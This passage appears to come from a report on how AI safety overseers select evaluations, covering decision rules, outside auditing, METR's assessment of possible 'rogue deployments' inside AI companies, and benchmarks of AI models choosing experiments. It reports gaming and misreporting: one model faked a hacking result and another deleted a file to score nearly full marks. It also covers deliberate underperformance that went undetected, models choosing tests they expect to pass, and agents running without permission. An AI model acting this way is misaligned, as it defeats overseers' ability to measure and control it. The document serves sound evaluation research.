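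Overseers can let others check tests they choose at their own discretion, and they can keep fixed tests secret. The British institute chooses its own tests but records its methods before it sees the model, so that its research directors and outside advisers can check them. The American classified benchmark is closer to a fixed test that companies can't see. It should be hard to prepare for and could allow fair comparisons between models, but only the few officials and developers who receive the results from the government can tell whether it does.

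## What improves the selection of tests

Most of the experiments on poor test selection studied students or online volunteers, rather than company staff or officials who choose tests case by case. If experience corrects these errors, overseers should mainly hire experienced people; otherwise, they also need procedures that would help anyone.

### Do experts choose better?

*Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) reviewed 30 years of research on how doctors reason. Accuracy seemed to depend less on a doctor's general strategy than on mastery of the particular field. If the same is true of safety testing, a good virologist may have no special talent for choosing cyber tests. Doctors also made recurring mistakes, such as forgetting facts that didn't fit a favoured diagnosis. But researchers had concentrated on errors without establishing how common they were, and Elstein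 and Schwarz thought expert reasoning was very likely right in most cases.

Experienced professionals make the same pricing error that Ambuehl and Li found in the laboratory. Hoffman (2016), in *How Is Information Valued?*, asked internet businesspeople to guess the price and quality of real websites, and paid them for correct answers. Before learning the answers, they could buy an imperfect signal. They paid too little for valuable signals and too much for weak ones, even after Hoffman allowed for their overconfidence and misuse of information. In an earlier version of the work, *How is Information (Under-) Valued?*, more than 80 per cent of them systematically underpaid for highly accurate signals. The businesspeople were doing something close to their normal jobs for real money, so they are a better guide to overseers than students are.

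Practice with feedback seems to help more than a job title. In *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010), 129 students sorted pictures of plankton into two species and were told after each picture whether they were right. They continued until they had mastered the probabilities or about two hours had passed. Those who had mastered them then sorted more plankton, but could look at only one feature of each, such as the eye or the claw. In one version, 70 per cent of the plankton belonged to species *a*.

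| | Feature F | Feature G |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it proves the species | 7% | 40% |
| Best accuracy after seeing it | 77% | 70% |

Feature G often proves that a specimen belongs to species *a*, but a student would have guessed *a* anyway. Feature F seldom proves which species a specimen belongs to, but when it does, it corrects a wrong guess. Someone seeking certainty would look at G, but the students tended to look at whichever feature improved their accuracy. They behaved differently when a questionnaire about aliens gave them the same probabilities in words, which is how overseers usually get probabilities, if they get them at all.

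The practice also has to match the stakes. In the experiments reported in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions* (Meder and Nelson, 2012), people who had learned from feedback on accuracy kept choosing features that improved accuracy, even when a different feature would have earned them more money. Others practised with unequal rewards and chose well while those rewards lasted. When the rewards became equal, they preferred a feature that would have been better under the old rewards but was now worse. A red-teamer who has spent years being credited for finding flaws may similarly keep looking for them when the decision requires a trustworthy all-clear.

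Safety teams rarely find out whether a model they cleared was dangerous, so their ordinary work gives them little of the feedback the students had. They could practise on simulated models with known dangers and realistic losses. This would take a few hours of staff time, though the skill might not carry over to real models.

None of these experiments studied an organisation. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (Lin and Tung, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mikosch and colleagues in which firms acquired more information than households and wanted more when exchange rates became more uncertain. Wanting more information when uncertainty rises is sensible, but the finding doesn't show whether firms pick the right kind.

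Colleagues can also correct one another. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored again. Estimated agreement was 53 per cent before the discussion and 68 per cent afterwards, although the later figure counts only judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which is easy to fix in conversation. But colleagues can also agree on a mistake, as Hoffman's businesspeople probably would have if they had compared prices.

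### Setting decision rules in advance

Before running a test, an overseer can write down what they will do after each possible result. If the action is the same for every result, as it would be for Test B at a prior of 0.20, the overseer can cancel the test. A written rule might also have helped the participants in Bastardi and Shafir's experiment who imagined being loan officers and gave a debt less weight after waiting to learn its size. If they had already written that a debt of either size was a reason to refuse the loan, they would have found it harder to treat the smaller debt as good news.

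*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends that experts agree on thresholds while they design a test. In its example, an official is deciding whether to allow an AI system that programmers inside a company, such as a power company, could use to attack their employer. The system meets the threshold if it writes code that spreads through a network and causes damage in 10 per cent of attempts. People can reasonably disagree about the 10 per cent, but they will have a much better discussion of it during the design than after the system has scored 12 per cent a week before launch.

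Companies have seldom published such rules. STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. Under one of its 28 checklist items, developers should report which results would show that their conclusion was wrong, and whether they recorded this before testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports stated such results concretely. For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven even partly. All three reports came out before the standard did, and company practice may have changed since.

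The same work shows how a small choice about a test can hide a danger. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test in a form that required one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder form it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report. But if OpenAI had written down before testing how large an improvement would worry it, somebody might have asked whether the easier form could detect an improvement of that size.

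A reporting standard can improve the choice of tests indirectly. A company that must say what a result would have meant would be embarrassed to have no answer, so it has a reason to drop tests for which it has none. The standard could also lead a company to choose tests that are easy to document. STREAM's first version leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, so a company that wanted a good score would have no reason to spend more on either.

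The main drawback of a fixed rule is that it can go out of date, like a fixed list of required tests. An overseer can instead treat the written rule as a default and record a reason for every departure. A determined manager can always find a reason, but a reviewer could use the record to count how many departures favoured release.

### Comparing rival explanations

An overseer can list the plausible explanations for a test result and ask how likely the result would be under each one, much as a doctor needs to know how common a symptom is under each possible diagnosis. Comparing these likelihoods often changes which test to run next.

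A high score can have explanations other than ability, and anyone who doesn't consider them can misread the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* describes a model that "solved" a hacking challenge by writing out a command and its result without running anything. The answer was evidently in its training data. Another AI system, whose score depended on reproducing a certain file, deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got nearly full marks.

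A low score can also understate a model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. With better tools and instructions, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

Suppose a newer model has failed a set of hacking tasks. The team thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the model lacks the ability and a 20 per cent chance that it has the ability but failed because the test was poorly set up.

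| Next test | Chance of failure if the ability is missing | Chance of failure if the ability is hidden | Chance that it is hidden after another failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same set-up | 95% | 90% | 19% |
| Same tasks, better set-up | 95% | 30% | 7% |

The model will probably fail whichever test the team chooses. A failure on new tasks would barely change the team's view, but a failure with a better set-up would lower its estimate of the chance of a hidden ability to below 10 per cent, the level at which the overseer in the worked example would relax protections. A team that only wants more evidence could easily choose the new tasks, which add to the number of tests it can report.

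Listing possible explanations takes little more than a meeting, but distinguishing between them can take much more work. A better set-up may need weeks of engineering, and a model that deliberately underperforms might still fail with it. Training the model on examples of the task can sometimes make it show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people can supply the examples, which rules out abilities that no human has.

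### Working out what a suite reveals together

In Guan's experiment, people chose much better when someone had already combined the sources for them. A safety team can do part of this work by listing the features its tests share, such as a judge, question format or set-up. To measure overlap directly, the team needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It could train several copies of a model to have known faults, run every candidate test on them, and record which faults each test finds. In this invented example, the team has planted 40 faults and can add only one more test.

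| Test | Faults found | Found only by adding this test |
|---|---|---|
| Existing audit | 28 | |
| Second audit | 26 | 2 |
| Check of the model's internal signals | 16 | 9 |

The second audit looks better by itself, but it would raise the total only to 30, while the check of internal signals would raise it to 37.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends some deliberate overlap between tests, because a capable model can fail a task through bad luck and a weaker one can pass by accident. Overlap is useful if the tests would go wrong for different reasons. For example, evaluators can check the result of one hacking task against another that needs the same skill but uses different software. The comparison doesn't help if both tasks crash on the same faulty tool.

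Planting faults takes computing power and skilled staff. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so a suite that found all 40 might still be poor at finding natural faults. The number of possible suites grows quickly with the number of tests, and there are already 15,504 ways to choose five tests from 20. The team can avoid comparing them all by adding tests one at a time, each time choosing the test that finds the most faults the suite has missed so far. This takes 90 comparisons, but it can overlook a pair of tests that are useful only together.

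### Estimating a rough value for each test

Hoffman's businesspeople and Ambuehl and Li's participants both priced good and bad information too similarly. An overseer who judges tests by intuition will probably make the same mistake, and a calculation showing that one test is worth ten times as much as another could correct it. The plankton experiment suggests that giving people the error rates isn't enough. Somebody should also work out what those rates mean for the decision, using the actual losses at stake.

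The priors remain disputed, but they don't always need to be precise. An overseer can estimate a low and a high value for each test and first discard any test whose high value is below its cost. The choice is harder when two tests have similar values. In the worked example, Test A is worth 4.95 and Test B 4.5 at a prior of 0.10, but at 0.05, A is worth only 0.48 and B 2.25. A's narrow lead at 0.10 is therefore a poor reason to choose it. The overseer should try nearby priors before deciding, and may do better to spend a day improving the estimate of the prior.

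There is little evidence that such calculations improve real choices. Elstein and Schwarz report that medical students quickly learn to combine a prior with a test result. They add that, in their experience, doctors trained in evidence-based medicine are more likely to reason this way, but that probably only a minority of doctors do so in daily practice. A safety team that learned the method in a workshop might abandon it within months unless the approval form required the numbers.

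Whoever supplies the estimates can choose them to get the result they want. A manager who wants to skip a test, for example, can halve the estimated loss. This would be harder if several people wrote down their estimates separately before discussing them. Comparing the estimates would also show how much of a disagreement about tests comes from disagreement about danger. Estimating takes staff time, so it is worthwhile for a trial that takes months but rarely for a benchmark that runs in an hour.

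### Letting an outside party choose

The remedies so far would help a company choose the tests that suit its own interests. When the company bore only 30 of the 100 units of harm, its best choice was Test B, but an outsider who counts all 100 would choose Test A. An outsider who only reviews finished tests, as METR (2026) mostly did with part of Anthropic's February report, can point out a weak test, but usually too late to replace it.

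*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors define the measures and criteria "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches". Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest, which matches the best current practice, would be the starting point for advanced AI generally, and the next would be the near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

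The proposal tries to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose three auditors would each independently flag a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time. The model has a 20 per cent chance of passing if the company must accept the first auditor's verdict, but a 49 per cent chance if the company can consult all three privately and publish the verdict it likes best. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

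They acknowledge that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" if its quality slips, and they suggest creating a body to oversee the auditors. Their case draws on experience with auditing elsewhere, such as of financial accounts and consumer products. Nobody has yet compared the tests auditors choose with those a company would have chosen. Auditing would also cost companies money, take up staff time and risk leaking secrets. It works only if the company acts on what the auditor finds, and a company that bore 20 of the 100 units of harm would have ignored a flag from Test A no matter who ran it.

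METR tried much of this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR ran its own evaluations, wrote a private report for each company, and then published a joint report in May, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

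METR chose its evidence to answer the specific question of whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It sorted the facts into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust, and it expected this to change within months. A company deciding whether to release a product might never have asked this question, because the danger doesn't depend on a release. METR (2026) later wrote in a progress report that the depth of its access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

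The companies had no right to approve the joint report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove confidential details, and any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. The published list of four would therefore look the same if a fifth company had left after seeing a worrying draft. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR still stood by those conclusions, but thought future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

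An outsider would face less of this pressure if a regulator chose it, its fee were fixed, and the company could not withdraw. The outsider might also learn less, because staff who volunteer for a project tend to explain more than staff who have to answer questions.

### Letting an AI model choose

AI models may soon be better than people at some of this work. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an AI model proposed experiments in words, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the model studied each report before proposing the next one. Everyone used the same coding agent, which separated skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. The eight tasks came from AI research and included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

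Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much chip time to reach a comparable result. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

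Some safety testing closely resembles these tasks. To draw out a model's full ability, evaluators search for the tools and instructions that produce the highest score, and they can see from each attempt whether they are getting closer. A model that finds a good set-up in half the time could help with one of the most common causes of missed dangers.

Choosing which danger to test for is different, because the overseer gets no score showing whether the choice was right. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and didn't measure whether they could pick one worth solving. They also ran four of the tasks without showing the model how they scored its work, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. This drop could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Without the score, an older model,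 Opus 4.5, mostly built its own tests from its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging the significance of results. The best human researchers began by measuring how much a result varied by chance, and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. In safety testing, failing to repeat tests could lead an overseer to relax protections because one test happened to find no problems.

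*TASTE* comes closer to the overseer's problem, and its results are less encouraging. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two proposals for safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. Most models did little better than chance. With 92 pairs of proposals, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The test also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the proposals they preferred may not be the ones that would have worked. It came out before Opus 5.5.

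If a model with hidden aims helps to choose tests for itself or a closely related model, it could propose tests that it expects to pass. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection, which suggests that staff might not notice. An overseer can reduce this risk by using another developer's model and leaving the final choice to people. Models might also refuse to help, as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both did on one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*.

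Models can also save money by predicting results, which lets overseers skip some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the predictions closed half the gap between a crude guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. But a safety test can be worth running even when its result is easy to predict. At a prior of 0.05, anyone who predicted that Test B would come back clean would be right 97.5 per cent of the time, yet the test is worth running for the other 2.5 per cent.

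*TasteVal* also provides weak evidence that decision rules help models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it was 1.38 times as efficient as before. But the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement, and the model also read more widely, so the written rules may not have helped.

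Evaluators could use the models with planted faults to test whether the skill carries over. They could give experts and AI models the same budget, let each choose tests, and count the faults each finds. The organisers would need to keep the faults secret and should include some that fit no category in the companies' frameworks.

### Dangers nobody has thought of

Every calculation of a test's value starts from a list of possible dangers, so it omits any danger missing from that list. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might identify a biological threat that no human expert has imagined. A dangerous ability could also appear at the same time as the milder one that evaluators may expect to see first.

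Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that more thorough testing of the present kind won't change this. Clean results can still lower the chance of danger enough to change a plan, but there is a limit to how far they can lower it. Suppose an overseer gives a 15 per cent chance to the listed dangers and 5 per cent to unlisted ones. Even if perfect tests rule out every listed danger, the chance of danger is still about 6 per cent. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model is 1,000, the overseer should relax protections only when that chance is below 1 per cent, so no choice among the listed tests could justify relaxing them.

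Only an open-ended search could help, such as giving skilled people time to explore a model without a target, or looking through records of real use for anything strange. Overseers can't calculate the value of this work in the usual way, so they will tend to favor tests whose value they can calculate. Setting aside a fixed share of the budget would protect it, though the size of that share would be a guess. AI models may not widen the search much yet. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted in *TasteVal*. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions.

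### Tests that lose value once known

A good test can become unreliable once people know about it. If the answers to a capability test leak into a model's training data, the model may pass from memory, and the test then raises a false alarm about a capability the model lacks. If a behavioural test leaks, the model may learn to behave well only in the tested situation, and the test then misses bad behaviour elsewhere. Overseers should therefore be more sceptical when a familiar capability test flags a model, and less reassured when a model behaves well in a familiar staged situation.

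Secrecy slows improvements in test selection, and Jaffe and Sherburn have kept their tasks secret. STREAM nevertheless asks developers to publish a sample question with an answer. Reed and colleagues think one example tells readers a lot without giving much away. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons on Claude Opus 4, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or looking up facts.

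*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* advises evaluators to estimate how long a suite will stay useful when they design it, and to consider varying the tasks at random. Varied tasks are harder for models to learn, but they make scores from different models harder to compare. An evaluator who built 500 tasks and used 50 new ones on each model would also run out after ten models, which would take about seven months if a model were released every three weeks.
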